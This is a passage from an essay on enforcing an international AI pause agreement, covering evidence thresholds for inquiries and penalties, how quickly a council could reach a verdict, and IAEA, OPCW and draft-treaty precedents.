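| Formally find a violation | 3 to 1 | 75% |
| Make the state give up AI chips | 9 to 1 | 90% |

At a probability of 70%, the disputed log would justify an inquiry and a temporary pause but not yet a finding. If the inquiry raised the probability to 92%, the council could also impose the penalty.

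Governments would probably write the thresholds in words, because nobody can measure a 25% chance of cheating precisely. Reasonable suspicion could be enough to open an inquiry, reasonable grounds to believe could justify a pause, and a finding could require clear and convincing evidence. Staff could also open inquiries and a judge could approve searches, so that a powerful state would have no veto until the council considered a finding.

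Low thresholds can invite abuse. If a body paused every project with a 25% chance of a violation, three out of four paused projects would involve no violation. A rival might file complaints to slow down a competitor or to see its code. A strict time limit on each pause would reduce the damage. Scher and colleagues cap challenge inspections at 20 a year in any one party's territory for a similar purpose. That cap would also help a state with more than 20 suspicious sites.

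### Can a verdict come in time?

AI development may move faster than any of these procedures. The IAEA Board took 22 months to find Iran in non-compliance after the Director General reported its main breaches. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) uses a mathematical model to estimate how much time an AI agreement would allow.

In the model, the leading country is six months ahead when both agree to pause. Each keeps adding computing power, which doubles every six months, so a country that cheats later in the pause can advance faster. A follower that secretly resumed its research would need 12 months to catch up with the paused leader at the start of the pause, but only 5.74 months after two years. The time left to respond is the catch-up time minus any delay in acting. Once the response time falls below 6.89 months, enough monitoring to deter cheating costs more than the agreement is worth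 to the parties. With no delay, this happens 18.9 months into the pause. By the same equations, if a verdict took three months, it would happen around month seven.

Gan calls the inputs illustrative, and several come from an example by the AI Futures Project, so these dates are not forecasts. The general point is more reliable, because every month a council spends on its verdict leaves the other side one less month to respond. Closely matched rivals would have even less time. For example, a follower six months behind the leader but with equal computing power would catch up in 4.4 months.

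Fact-finding could fit into that period. OPCW inspectors must submit their final report within 30 days of the end of a challenge inspection. The MIRI draft allows five days to answer a complaint, half the Chemical Weapons Convention's limit, and requires access to a suspected site within 24 hours of the Council's decision to inspect. But its article on disputes sets no deadline for the Council's ruling. Negotiations delayed the first finding against Iran, and an AI council would also be tempted to wait. Scher and colleagues hope the process will be quick enough for states to wait for a ruling before they use force, but they concede that no agreement can stop a state from acting when it thinks its security requires it.

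An agreement could let inspectors pause suspected work before any verdict. The pause would continue unless the council voted to lift it, so a deadlock would not allow a violator to finish the work. The MIRI draft partly does this. Its technical body can pause a declared training run that shows worrying capabilities, and its Director-General can tighten some limits for 30 days without the Council's approval.

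Retaliating before a verdict would be faster but much more dangerous. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* notes that nuclear powers can detect a missile launch by radar, whereas warnings of dangerous AI progress would come from experts who disagree with one another. If a government destroyed a rival's data centres because of a mistaken warning, a later ruling could not undo the damage.

Some breaches would be over before anyone could order a pause. Scher cites an estimate that researchers developed about half of the innovations behind two well-known AI models with less computing power than eight high-end chips provide. Agents on hidden machines might finish work of that size before another government noticed, and no penalty can undo what the state has learned. A verdict then can only punish the state and deter others, so it is worth taking the time to get it right. Speed matters more for a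 training run that lasts months, because an early pause can still keep the state from getting the finished model.
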